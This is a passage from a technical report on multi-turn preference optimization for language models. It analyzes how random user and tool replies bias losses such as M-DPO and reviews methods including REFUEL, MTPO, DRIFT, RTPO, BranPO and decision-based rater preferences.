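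Real users' replies are probably more random than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were more uniform and cooperative, gave more information at the start, and pushed back less when something went wrong. A chance term estimated from simulated conversations is therefore likely to be too small for real ones, and its expected values may also be wrong.

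*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) comes closest to an experiment that varies only the outside reply. Its method, DIVERT, was built to find agents' failures. It saves the conversation, the tools' state and the random seed before each user turn, then restores them and continues with a different user message. Across 1,200 continuations, the less a new message resembled the original, the more the rest of the conversation diverged. With 12 conversations per task, replacing four full runs with such branches raised the average number of tasks with at least one failure from 78 to 81 across three customer-service domains.

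Changing a single user message can expose failures that full reruns miss. But DIVERT picks the most unusual of three candidate messages, so its results don't measure how much outcomes vary under ordinary user behavior.

To estimate that variance, a developer would have to restore the state after the model's reply and sample the user's reply many times. Li makes the same point about separating luck from choice, and considers the unknown number of samples required to be the most important open problem in that analysis. In the running example, conversations that begin with a question average 0.55 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so distinguishing that average from 0.6 by two standard errors takes about 400 continuations of the same question.

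## The whole-trajectory derivation and the optimum no policy can reach

A much shorter derivation of the multi-turn loss seems to remove the chance term altogether. It treats everything after the prompt, including the user's messages, as one long response and repeats the single-prompt argument. Let p_π(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ when the model follows policy π, and p_ref(τ) its probability under the reference policy. The steps are:

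1. Of all probability distributions over trajectories, the one with the highest expected utility minus β times its divergence from p_ref is p̃(τ) = p_ref(τ) exp(U(τ)/β) / Z̃(s). Here Z̃(s) is the sum of p_ref(τ) exp(U(τ)/β) over all trajectories that start from the prompt s.
2. Rearranging gives U(τ) = β log(p̃(τ)/p_ref(τ)) + β log Z̃(s). Both trajectories in a pair start from s, so the last term cancels.
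3. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the model's replies and of the outside replies. The outside replies have the same probabilities whichever policy the model follows, so they cancel in the ratio. Only π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) remains for each of the model's replies.

The whole-trajectory derivation has one normalizer instead of one per turn, and no step assumes that users are predictable. It gives the M-DPO loss, apparently for any environment. Xiong and colleagues call this substitution a natural idea but warn that it "does not always lead to the optimal policy". Their own turn-by-turn derivation gives the same loss only when outside replies are deterministic.

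The mistake is in step 3. Step 1 optimizes over all distributions of trajectories, including those in which users don't behave like real users. Step 3 is valid only if some policy would produce the optimum, p̃, with real users. When replies are random, usually no such policy exists.

### How the optimum changes the user

To compute the tilted distribution p̃ for the ambiguous request, we multiply the reference policy's probabilities for the three possible conversations by e^1.2, e² and 1, then divide by Z̃(s) = 3.917.

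| Conversation | Reference policy | Tilted distribution | True optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now | 0.500 | 0.424 | 0.525 |
| Ask, useful reply | 0.275 | 0.519 | 0.261 |
| Ask, user leaves | 0.225 | 0.057 | 0.214 |
| Useful replies per question | 55% | 90% | 55% |

In the tilted distribution, users reply usefully to 90 percent of questions. This raises the apparent value of asking from 0.55 to β log(0.55 × e² + 0.45) = 0.754, so the tilted distribution favors asking even though answering is better under the true objective.

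The maximum in step 1 is β log Z̃(s) = 0.683, but no policy can achieve more than 0.576 with real users. A model that copied the tilted distribution's choices would ask 57.6 percent of the time. With real users it would get 0.565 after the penalty, which is less than the reference policy gets without any training.

The outside replies don't cancel in step 3 because their probabilities differ between p̃ and p_ref. They contribute β log(p̃(o|s,a)/P(o|s,a)), which is +0.246 after a useful reply and −0.754 after a departure. These are the utilities of 1 and 0 minus 0.754, the inflated value of asking. The chance term therefore remains, but with 0.754 as the expected value instead of 0.55.

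Changing the derivation doesn't change what the policy learns from the loss. With masked outside replies and annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the fitted log-ratio is still 0.045 higher for answering than for asking, close to the correct 0.05. In the tilted distribution, the log-ratio is 0.154 lower for answering than for asking.

Without the mask, however, the tilted distribution can become the actual target. If the reference model predicts users' replies correctly, the model in training can fit every preference exactly by raising its predicted probability of a useful reply to 0.90 and asking 57.6 percent of the time. It would ask too often because it had learned to overestimate how often users give useful replies.

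### Risk-seeking and control as inference

This problem was known long before DPO. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviewed a way of turning decision problems into questions about probability. Each step gets a binary variable that marks it as "optimal" with probability exp(reward), where rewards are shifted so that they are never positive. Conditioning on every step being optimal gives the tilted distribution over trajectories, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls Levine's tutorial a key reference for this approach, which continues earlier work on optimal control by Todorov (2009).

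Conditioning on success changes beliefs about the user as well as the model. If we learn that a conversation went well after the model asked a question, we should conclude that the user probably replied usefully. That inference is sensible for that conversation, but it doesn't make the next user more likely to reply usefully.

Levine shows the effect on the value of an action. In this report's notation, the tilted distribution replaces the expected value of the next prefix with

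β log E_{o∼P(·|s,a)}[exp(V(s,a,o)/β)]

The exponential gives good outcomes far more weight than bad ones, so one excellent outcome can outweigh several likely disasters. Levine calls the resulting behavior risk-seeking and explains it as that of an agent that believes it can influence its environment but incurs a penalty for changing it. In the example, raising the probability of a useful reply from 0.55 to 0.90 increases the expected utility of asking to 0.900. The penalty for changing the user's behavior is 0.147, which leaves 0.754.

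The optimism grows as β falls. When β is large, the tilted value is roughly the average plus the variance divided by 2β, so the bonus for risk is small. Asking looks better than answering for any β below about 2.4. Whatever β is, a question is actually better than a certain reward of 0.6 only if it gets a useful reply more than 60 percent of the time. Under the tilted value, that threshold drops to 36 percent at β = 0.5 and to 1.8 percent at DPO's default of β = 0.1.

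Levine holds the environment fixed and looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the tilted distribution. This restores the ordinary expected value in Q and the backward recursion that defines the soft values. DMPO's infeasible occupancies also come from solving an optimization problem with a constraint missing.

Both versions draw on the same literature. Levine credits one form of the exponential model to Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis, and Xiong and colleagues cite that thesis as a source for the recursion that uses expected values. A citation to the thesis is therefore not enough to identify which of the two optima a paper refers to.

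### Why the two optima coincide when replies are deterministic

The two optima are the same if each prefix and model reply determine the outside reply, as in the earlier two-turn example. To prove this for any number of turns, let G be the total reward from a prefix onward, and define the tilted value of the prefix as

W(s) = β log E_ref[exp(G/β) | s]

The expectation is over conversations that continue from s under the reference policy. No outside reply follows the last turn, so W and V both equal β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) there.

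Now suppose W = V at every prefix that can come next. Splitting off the current turn gives

exp(W(s)/β) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(r(s,a)/β) E_{o∼P(·|s,a)}[exp(V(s,a,o)/β)]

If only one outside reply is possible, the expectation on the right has a single term. Each policy reply a then contributes π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β), and these terms sum to Z(s). So W(s) = V(s), and working backwards gives the same equality at every prefix.

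The tilted probability of a reply is its term divided by the sum, which equals π⋆(a|s). Tilting also can't change the probability of an outside reply if that probability is already 1. The tilted distribution and the optimal policy therefore give every trajectory the same probability.

When replies are random, the average of the exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average, so the tilted value is never too low. It is correct only if every possible outside reply leads to a prefix with the same soft value, in which case the chance term is zero.

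Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply this result in *Q♯*. They train a second, smaller model to predict the distribution of final rewards if the reference model finishes the text, without changing the reference model's weights. Averaging exp(reward/β) over the predicted distribution gives the soft action value without working backwards through the turns. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to guide a 70-billion-parameter one.

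Zhou and colleagues explicitly assume deterministic transitions and note that language models satisfy this assumption, because each step only appends the model's own text to the prefix. This is true only within a single response. If a user replied partway through, the predicted rewards would also reflect chance variation in the user's reply, and averaging their exponentials would make the guided model risk-seeking.

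### Measuring distance from the true optimum

The optimal policy also produces a distribution over trajectories when it talks to real users. Call it p⋆. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026), an appendix compares this distribution with that of the reference policy. In the notation used here, with C(τ) for the chance term, the result is

β log(p⋆(τ)/p_ref(τ)) = U(τ) − C(τ) − V(s)

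For the tilted distribution, the right-hand side is U(τ) − β log Z̃(s) instead. The true optimum reweights a trajectory by U − C, its utility minus the part due to chance. Both conversations that begin with a question have U − C = 0.55, whether or not the user stays, so their probabilities change by the same factor, 0.950, and the proportion of useful replies stays at 55 percent. Tilting multiplies the successful conversation's probability by 1.886 and the failed one's by 0.255.

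Liu then proves that the shortfall of any policy is β times the divergence between its trajectories and those of the optimum. If J(π) is the expected utility of a policy minus its penalty, then

V(s) − J(π) = β KL(p_π ‖ p⋆)

This holds for random replies too. The proof averages the previous formula over the policy's own trajectories. The chance term averages to zero under every policy because, once the prefix and the model's reply are given, the policy does not affect how an outside reply is drawn.

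For the model that asks 57.6 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.0205. Multiplying by β = 0.5 gives a shortfall of 0.010, which is the gap between 0.576 and 0.565. For the reference policy, the shortfall is only 0.0006.

Liu's proof covers discounting, represented as a fixed probability of stopping after each action. The chance term then need not vanish even when every transition is deterministic, because the stopping point is still random. The same applies to a conversation that a user may abandon at any time.

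There is a similar formula for the tilted distribution:

J(π) = β log Z̃(s) − β KL(p_π ‖ p̃)

This is also true when replies are random, and π⋆ still minimizes the divergence, but no policy can bring the divergence to zero. In the example, β times the divergence is at least 0.683 − 0.576 = 0.107. With p⋆ as the target, a policy can reach zero. The difference matters if a method minimizes the divergence in the opposite direction, because the two directions give the same best policy only when some policy can match the target exactly.

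### DRIFT and its fixed feedback

In *DRIFT*, Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the tilted distribution in a setting where it is valid. A model attempts a problem, and a verifier checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the model receives a fixed message, such as "Incorrect. Please think again.", and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. Mu and colleagues state in their problem setup that transitions are deterministic, and their proof of the tilted formula considers only the trajectories this protocol allows.

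They start from the formula for J(π) above, but minimize KL(p̃ ‖ p_π) instead of KL(p_π ‖ p̃). Training then takes less computation, because they can sample all trajectories once from the reference policy instead of generating new ones throughout training. They weight each trajectory by exp(R/β), where R is its return, divide by the average weight for that problem, and then run supervised fine-tuning on the weighted data.

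Mu and colleagues prove that the two directions have the same minimizers if some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the tilted distribution exactly. Determinism makes this possible in principle. With random user replies, even a model of unlimited capacity could not reproduce the distribution, because it doesn't control what users write.

Reversing the divergence then changes the result. In the ambiguous-request example, weighted fine-tuning on every model reply gives successful conversations with a question a weight of 1.886, failed ones 0.255, and immediate answers 0.848. The trained model asks a question 57.6 percent of the time, however much data it gets. At β = 0.1, the value Mu and colleagues use, it asks 97 percent of the time, while the optimal policy asks 38 percent.

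This problem doesn't arise in DRIFT's experiments, where the method works well. With up to five attempts per question, average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 46.4 to 60.5 percent for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and from 48.1 to 55.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strongest online reinforcement learning baseline reached 60.2 and 56.1 percent. DRIFT also departs from its theory by training only on the last reply in each trajectory. Since an episode stops at the first correct answer, every earlier reply is a failed attempt, and training on those replies too gave lower accuracy.

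Changing the wording of the feedback made little difference to performance. This suggests that random wording alone would do little harm here, since it would hardly change the soft value of the next prefix. Feedback that is sometimes wrong or sometimes contains a useful hint would change it more. Mu and colleagues leave random feedback from people to future work.

### A derivation with sampled tool outputs

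In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026), Truong, Pandey and colleagues use the same formula without that restriction. A trainable planner chooses tools, while separate modules run the tools, check whether the evidence is sufficient and write the final answer. The paper describes the tool outputs, the checks and the final answer as samples from probability distributions. Its derivation nevertheless takes the tilted distribution over whole trajectories as the planner's optimal policy and substitutes it into DPO, without assuming that the modules are deterministic.

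If the modules are deterministic, stating that assumption repairs the derivation. A calculator would satisfy it, but live search or a checker that samples its verdict might not. If the modules' outputs are random in ways that affect success, the supposed optimum requires the tools to return better results and the checker to make more favorable decisions than they really do, and the planner controls neither.

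Truong and colleagues add a second loss, which compares the planner's log-ratios at matched pairs of individual steps from the two trajectories. An algorithm matches steps by whether they have the same action and tool and by how much the text in their memories overlaps. The matched steps usually have different prefixes, so a start term can remain even if every module is deterministic.

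## Training only on the reply at the branch point

The chance term enters the comparison because M-DPO adds up the log-ratios of several replies, with users' messages in between. A loss that covers only the first differing reply avoids it. The optimal log-ratio of any reply is Q(s,a) − V(s), so for two replies a and a′ to the same prefix

β log(π⋆(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) − β log(π⋆(a′|s)/π_ref(a′|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)

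V(s) is the only term that needs to cancel, and it does because both replies follow the same prefix. Q already averages over everything a user or tool might write next, so the equation holds however random those messages are. In the ambiguous-request example, the equation gives 0.600 − 0.550 = 0.05 in favor of answering, whether or not the user in a particular conversation stays.

The single-prompt DPO argument applies here with Q in place of the reward. If annotators preferred a to a′ with probability σ(Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)), the ordinary DPO loss on these two replies would recover the optimal policy at s. Each pair trains the reply at only one turn, so a developer needs pairs at every turn. The developer also needs labels that reflect Q, which are harder to get.

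### What the label has to measure

Q(s,a) is an average over continuations. A developer who runs only one continuation per reply and asks annotators which conversation is better gets the same biased preferences as before, with a fitted difference of −0.165 at k = 10. Dropping the later replies from the loss doesn't change this difference, because their log-ratios were zero in that example.

Averaging a few continuations before picking a winner doesn't help much either. With one continuation, asking beats answering 55 percent of the time. With three, this rises to 57 percent, because two useful replies out of three average 0.67, which is enough for asking to win. With 100, asking still wins about 13 percent of the time. If the reply with the higher Q were always labeled the winner, DPO would have no finite optimum, and the gap in log-ratios would keep growing instead of stopping at 0.05.

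One continuation per reply is enough to rank replies if every outcome is either a success or a failure and the developer discards ties. If the two replies succeed with probabilities p and q, the first wins the remaining comparisons with probability

p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)) = σ(log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)))

DPO then learns the difference in the log-odds of success. For success rates of 0.60 and 0.55, that difference is 0.205, whereas the difference in the rates themselves is 0.05, so DPO preserves the order but not the scale. The reversal in the running example requires a graded outcome such as 0.6.

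It also matters which policy writes the later replies. The Q in the equation is defined for the case where the regularized optimal policy writes all of them, and it subtracts the penalty on those replies. The two-turn version of the example shows how much the choice of policy matters. In it, the user always answers the question, and the model then gives a full or a hasty answer.

| Continuation after the question | Value of asking |
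|---|---|
| Optimal policy, penalty subtracted | 0.810 |
| Optimal policy, reward only | 0.866 |
| Reference policy, reward only | 0.750 |
| A model that gives the hasty answer 90 percent of the time | 0.550 |

An immediate answer is worth 0.6 in every row. With the last model, the labels would favor answering immediately over asking, even with an unlimited number of continuations, because that model doesn't make good use of the user's reply. These labels would be correct for that model but wrong for the optimal policy.

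### How REFUEL trains on one reply

REFUEL, which Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, trains on single replies and replaces the preference label with a difference in rewards. Each round starts from the current model π_t and works as follows:

1. The model talks to a user up to a randomly chosen turn, which gives a prefix s.
2. The model writes two independent replies to s, a and a′.
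3. The same model continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores each complete conversation, giving R and R′.
4. Training minimizes the squared error below, and the result becomes π_{t+1}.

[ (1/η) ( log(π(a|s)/π_t(a|s)) − log(π(a′|s)/π_t(a′|s)) ) − (R − R′) ]²

Here 1/η corresponds to β, and π_t replaces the fixed reference policy. The formula comes from maximizing the expected value of the next reply minus a penalty for moving away from π_t. The solution has the same form as DPO's, but the immediate reward is replaced by Q_t(s,a), the expected final reward if π_t continues the conversation after a. The normalizer therefore cancels between a and a′, as it does in DPO. The difference Q_t(s,a) − Q_t(s,a′) is not observable, but R − R′ equals it on average.

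Squared error makes this average sufficient. In the original example, the reward for answering minus the reward for asking is −0.4 with probability 0.55 and +0.6 with probability 0.45. If the fitted difference is d, the expected loss is

0.55(d + 0.4)² + 0.45(d − 0.6)² = (d − 0.05)² + 0.2475

The squared loss is lowest at d = 0.05, the correct gap. The 0.2475 that remains is the variance of the outcome after the question, which no policy can remove. The logistic loss averages preference probabilities instead of rewards, so the location of its minimum depends on the shape of the logistic curve. But the squared loss needs numerical rewards, because a preference doesn't record how much better the winner was.

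An unbiased target can still be very noisy. At d = 0 the expected loss is 0.2500, only 1 percent above the minimum, so it again takes about 400 samples to detect the gap. REFUEL collects one pair per prompt in each round, so the model has to average out the noise by generalizing across similar prompts.

Repeated rounds also move the policy away from DPO's target, the regularized optimum. With η = 2, the first round in the example reaches that optimum by raising the probability of answering from 50 to 52.5 percent. The second round starts from the new policy and raises it to 55.0 percent, and after 50 rounds the model would answer 99.3 percent of the time. The penalty limits the size of each step but doesn't keep the model near its starting point. REFUEL therefore approaches the policy with the highest reward, which in this example always answers.

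Gao and colleagues therefore state their guarantee in terms of reward. After T rounds, at least one of the trained policies earns nearly as much reward as any comparison policy whose prefixes and replies the training data cover. The shortfall grows with the number of turns, the regression error and 1/√T. They also show that fitting differences in Q is easier than fitting Q itself, because the model doesn't have to represent the part of Q that depends only on the prefix. In one case they construct, a simple class of models fits the differences perfectly, while its best direct fit of Q has a mean squared error of 1.

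### REFUEL's results

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it for two rounds on conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B-it simulating the user. The prompts came from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks and general chat. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the model before training on 500 test prompts.

The baselines included DPO and REBEL, an earlier single-turn method with the same squared loss as REFUEL. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over the five turns.

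| Training data | DPO | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Last turn, replies from the dataset | 45.8 | 46.7 |
| Last turn, new replies to prefixes from the dataset | 51.6 | 51.5 |
| Last turn, new replies to the model's own prefixes | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, continuations from prefixes in the dataset | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, continuations from the model's own prefixes (REFUEL) | – | 56.6 |

In the first three rows, no user message follows the trained reply, so randomness in later turns can't affect the label, and the two losses differ by less than a point. The squared loss leads by the most, 1.5 points, in the row where simulated users reply afterwards. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is weak because a single win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points.

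A larger gain, about 2.5 points, came from using the model's own prefixes. Gao and colleagues explain this gain by covariate shift, because the histories in a model's own conversations differ from those written by another model. REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model also beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama at the fourth turn (57.2 against 53.0) and the fifth (58.6 against 55.4), but the larger model was ahead over all five turns, at 61.2.

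In a second experiment, the user's questions came from existing dialogues and did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL still had the highest win rates, with 82.8 percent on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (80.2 for the best baseline) and 79.6 percent on UltraInteract (73.4 for the best baseline). Random user replies cannot explain this advantage, because both continuations of a prefix received the same questions.

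### Expected preferences instead of expected rewards

For conversations that have no reward to average, *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Shani and colleagues, averages preferences instead. Its algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), defines the value of a reply as the expected probability that the finished conversation will be preferred to one by a comparison policy, minus the penalties on the model's replies along the way. The comparison conversation starts from the opening prompt rather than from the current prefix, so a reply gets credit for beating conversations that never reached that prefix.

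MTPO uses the current policy as its own opponent and updates every prefix by

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s)^{αη} π_t(a|s)^{1−αη} exp(η Q_t(s,a))

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η is the step size. The expectation over users' replies is inside Q_t, so no chance term remains. Unlike REFUEL, MTPO keeps the original reference policy in every update. Shani and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the policy's divergence from the equilibrium falls in proportion to 1/t. At that point the policy that continues the conversations is the one the method is looking for. With a learned reward in place of preferences, the same procedure converges to the regularized optimum that DPO aims at.

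Expected preference can favor a different reply than expected utility does, though. Suppose judges always choose the better outcome and the current model asks half the time. Counting ties as half a win, a conversation that opens with a question beats one from the current model 52.5 percent of the time, and one that opens with an immediate answer does so 47.5 percent of the time. MTPO would therefore shift toward asking, even though answering has the higher average utility. This shift fits MTPO's objective, which is to find the policy that wins most often.

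Shani and colleagues tested a form of single-turn training with branch labels as a baseline. One model played a teacher and another played the student. At each turn, the researchers sampled two teacher replies, continued both conversations, and compared the endings. Labels from these continuations did no better than labels from a judge who rated the two replies directly. With ordinary RLHF, the model trained on direct labels won 51.5 percent of comparisons against the model trained on continuation labels. MTPO beat the RLHF model trained on continuation labels 60.4 percent of the time.

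Shani and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that a value estimated for the current policy becomes biased as training changes that policy. The comparison doesn't isolate this effect, because MTPO also trains a separate network to estimate values and updates all turns.

In a reward-based test, a model played a car dealer trying to get a high price. MTPO's average price was 57.1, close to the 58.4 from reinforcement learning with the price as the reward. So the difference between expected preference and expected reward was small in this test.

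### Dialogue trees and the number of continuations

Two systems build trees of simulated counseling conversations and use DPO to train on the replies at the branches. *Preference Tree Optimization* simulates motivational interviewing, a style of counseling that helps people find their own reasons to change. At each turn, the model writes several candidate replies. The conversation continues from each candidate for five more messages, with GPT-3.5 playing the patient, and a second copy of GPT-3.5 then scores it. The best and worst candidates become a DPO pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation then continues from the best reply, and the process repeats at the next turn.

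Only the candidate replies enter the loss, so it has exactly the one-turn form. But each candidate's score comes from a single continuation, so choosing the best and worst candidates favors luck. Suppose there are four candidates in the running example, two questions and two immediate answers. In 49.5 percent of cases, the user replies usefully to one question and leaves after the other, so one question is the best candidate and the other is the worst. Training then prefers one question's wording over the other's because of what the user happened to do. In the remaining cases, training prefers asking over answering immediately 60 percent of the time.

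A look-ahead of zero messages removes this luck but hides the reply's consequences. The study compared it with the five-message version over seven rounds of training on Llama-2-7B. The untrained model scored 3.45 on average over 96 simulated patients. The best model without look-ahead scored 3.78, and the best with look-ahead scored 3.98. The difference between these two models is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.08), but the look-ahead version scored higher in all seven rounds. The benefit of including some consequences seems to have outweighed the extra noise, at least when the same model plays the patient and the judge.

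*Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes DACT, which averages over more continuations. From a selected turn, the coach writes three utterances, the simulated client gives three responses to each, and both repeat this once, which produces 81 complete paths. A judge scores every coach utterance on three skills. The value of an utterance is its own score plus the discounted average value of what follows. For each of the first three utterances, this average covers three client responses and nine later coach utterances. No coach utterance follows the later ones, so their value is only their own score.

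DPO trains on one preferred and one rejected utterance, and the preferred one must score at least as high on all three skills and higher on at least one. This should remove some noisy labels, although a cooperative client can raise all three scores at once.

The paper describes the pairing rule both as pairing utterances with the same prefix and as pairing utterances at the same level of a tree. These rules differ greatly at the second level, where only 27 of the 351 possible pairs share a prefix. The start term would not cancel in the other 324 pairs.

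DACT also trains the client, with the preferences reversed, to write messages that make the coach perform worse. The values therefore reflect an increasingly difficult client rather than a typical one. The trained coach still did well with clients it had not trained with. Across four kinds of client, it averaged 4.24 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.99 for GPT-5.5 with the scoring rubric in its prompt and 2.77 for the coach before DPO.

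When the researchers kept the client fixed during training, the coach reached 3.10 after 12 rounds, compared with 4.25 for the full method. The test client came from the full method's training, which may exaggerate the gap.

A trained practitioner reviewed 80 of the system's preferences and agreed with 62. Agreement fell from 90 percent in the third round to 65 percent in the ninth, then rose to 75 percent in the twelfth. The practitioner saw the history and the two utterances but not the simulated continuations, so this check supports the judge's standard for good coaching more than its estimates of what happens later.

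The work on these systems doesn't directly test how much averaging a label needs. On SOTOPIA, DPO on the first reply alone scored below the multi-reply methods, but its labels came from the best of five sessions, so that result doesn't settle the question.

### Shared prefixes in reinforcement learning

Policy-gradient methods can use the same one-turn comparison without turning it into a preference. GRPO samples a group of trajectories and scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Part of that score reflects the situation before the reply. RTPO, the method of Li and colleagues, removes that part by comparing replies to the same prefix, and it trains only on that turn's tokens. Randomness in later turns still affects each score, but it averages out because the update is linear in the score.

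RTPO also controls which model continues the conversation. It first runs one complete trajectory to obtain the prefixes, then trains the turns from last to first. At each turn, it restores the saved environment and uses the newly updated model to finish every sibling's conversation. In the two-turn example, this would train the model to give full answers before training it to choose between asking and answering. Asking would then be worth close to 1, rather than the 0.55 it is worth when a hasty model continues the conversation. However, the turns appear to share one set of weights, so training an early turn could still change the model's replies at later ones.

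Li and colleagues compared fresh continuations with old ones reweighted to account for the changed model. On three search benchmarks, fresh continuations gave 64 correct answers out of 403, against 44 for the old ones. On a fourth, which usually needs less searching, the two were nearly equal (254 and 261 out of 2,096). This is some evidence that old continuations give worse values when many turns remain.

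With Qwen3-8B, RTPO averaged 61.7 percent over eight mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, compared with 53.7 percent for GRPO. Those runs also differed in how they handled long histories. When every method used full histories, RTPO averaged 79.1 percent on four mathematics sets and the next best method averaged 78.2 percent, so the benefit from credit assignment alone looks small.

*BranPO* also branches from a shared prefix, but trains on everything after the branch. It cuts a finished trajectory near the end, samples new continuations, and keeps those whose outcome is the opposite of the original's. On hard questions, it moves the cut further back until it finds such a continuation or runs out of attempts. The update raises the probability of the successful suffix and lowers that of the failed one, which the paper compares to DPO. Because a suffix can contain several replies and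 tool outputs, every reply in it can get credit for a lucky search result.

Keeping only branches with opposite outcomes guarantees a contrast but distorts the estimated value of the prefix. BranPO rewards the shared prefix with the average outcome of its branches. When one success and one failure remain, that average is 0.5, even if continuations from the prefix succeed only one time in ten.

The method also divides each score by the standard deviation within its group, as GRPO does, and this can undo the benefit of averaging rewards. In a group of one question and one immediate answer from the running example, the question's score becomes +1 if the user replies usefully and −1 if the user leaves. The question's average score is +0.10, so training favors it even though it is the worse reply, just as it does when the better outcome always gets the label. The effect fades in large groups,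 and the order doesn't reverse when the only outcomes are success and failure. RTPO avoids the problem by subtracting the siblings' average without dividing.

On four sets of questions that require several searches, BranPO gave exactly the right answer 42.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 38.9 percent for the next best method. In a preliminary experiment that suggests why late branches help, the researchers cut trajectories just before the final answer and sampled 32 continuations from each. The share of questions with at least one correct continuation was 10 to 25 percent higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Much of the random variation in outcomes after a branch can therefore come from the model's own later replies, which further training can improve.

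## Removing the chance term: preferences over decisions and value estimates

Training only on the reply at the branch point avoids the chance term, but each pair then teaches the model about a single turn. A developer who wants to keep several turns in the loss has to address the chance term, for example by having raters judge the model's decisions instead of the outcome, by estimating the term and correcting for it, or by making users and tools less random while collecting data.

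### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The optimal log-ratio of a reply is Q − V, which measures how good the reply was given the conversation up to that point. Suppose a rater adds up Q − V over the model's replies in each conversation and tends to prefer the higher total, with the usual logistic noise. The M-DPO loss then models this rater's preferences exactly. Q already averages over outside replies, so no chance term arises. No soft values remain either, so the two conversations don't need a shared prefix or a common end.

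In the ambiguous-request example, this rater values answering 0.05 more than asking, whatever the user does next. The table compares this rater with one who judges outcomes. The log-odds of each rater's preference are ten times the difference that rater perceives (k = 10).

| Rater judges | Prefers the answer if the user replies usefully | Prefers the answer if the user leaves | Fitted difference |
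|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | 1.8% | 99.8% | −0.165 |
| Decisions | 62.2% | 62.2% | +0.500 |

When the preferences are over decisions, the fitted difference is correct. Such preferences would also fix the problem with SDPO's truncated segments, since a rater can recognize a good question without seeing how the session ended.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed this kind of preference under the name of regret. The regret of an action is V − Q, where both values assume the best possible behavior and include no penalty, so the best action has zero regret. If nothing is random, the regret of a segment is the value of its first state, minus the rewards earned, minus the value of its last state. With random transitions, this quantity also contains the chance term, with ordinary values in place of soft ones. At each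 step, that term equals the reward plus the value of the next state, minus Q. Knox and colleagues add it back, which leaves V − Q.

Preferences over outcomes can hide which decision is best. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky action earns either a prize or −10 with equal probability. A rater who always prefers the better outcome ranks winning first, the safe action second and losing third, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the safe action is better on average when the prize is 9, and the risky one is better when it is 11. A rater who judges decisions ranks the two risky outcomes equally, and places both above the safe action only if the prize exceeds 10.

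### Do raters ignore luck?

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. Regret predicted these preferences better than the sum of rewards did, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.57 against 0.62 (random guessing gives 0.69). People considered where a segment left the van as well as the reward it had collected. The van's movements were deterministic, so the experiment does not show how luck affects preferences.

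Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separate regret from a measure they call change in expected return. This is the total reward in a segment plus the value of its last state, minus the value of its first state. It equals the sum of Q − V plus the chance term, so a rater who uses it gives credit for luck. The two measures are identical in deterministic tasks, so the earlier data can't be used to distinguish them. The paper illustrates the difference with a vehicle that enters a tunnel and comes out at a random exit, one of which ends the trip with a large loss. A lucky trip can have the better outcome even though entering the tunnel was the worse decision.

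Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether raters can learn to use a particular measure. Showing raters each segment's regret or total reward brought their choices close to the intended measure, as did training them to apply it. Showing these values requires already knowing the reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Training may not carry over to new domains. In a follow-up, raters tested in a new domain failed to follow one of the measures, possibly because of fatigue. Changing only the wording of the question also helped, but the effect was significant only for some measures in some settings.

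Ratings that only partly discount luck would still be useful. If a rater at k = 10 gives luck half its full weight, the fitted difference in the example is +0.06, which has the right sign but is far below 0.5. At a quarter of the full weight, the difference is +0.33. The sign becomes wrong once luck gets more than about 57 percent of its full weight.

Model judges can also score either outcomes or decisions, depending largely on their instructions. On SOTOPIA, GPT-4o scores how fully a character achieved its goal, which is an outcome. The judge in DACT scores each utterance for coaching skill, which is closer to a decision. An answer checker checks only the outcome. Hiding the rest of the conversation from a judge would remove luck, but the judge might then undervalue clarifying questions, as Zhang suspected annotators did.

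A decision rater must also know how users usually behave. If the rater believes that 70 percent of users reply usefully but only 55 percent do, the rater will value asking at 0.70. At k = 10, the fitted difference would be −1.0, a larger error than an outcome rater causes. More labels from the same rater wouldn't correct it, because those labels contain no information about what real users did. Outcome labels contain that information, but with noise. Knox and colleagues note that the regret model assumes people can recognize good decisions, which is less true where they lack expertise.

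### Contrastive preference learning

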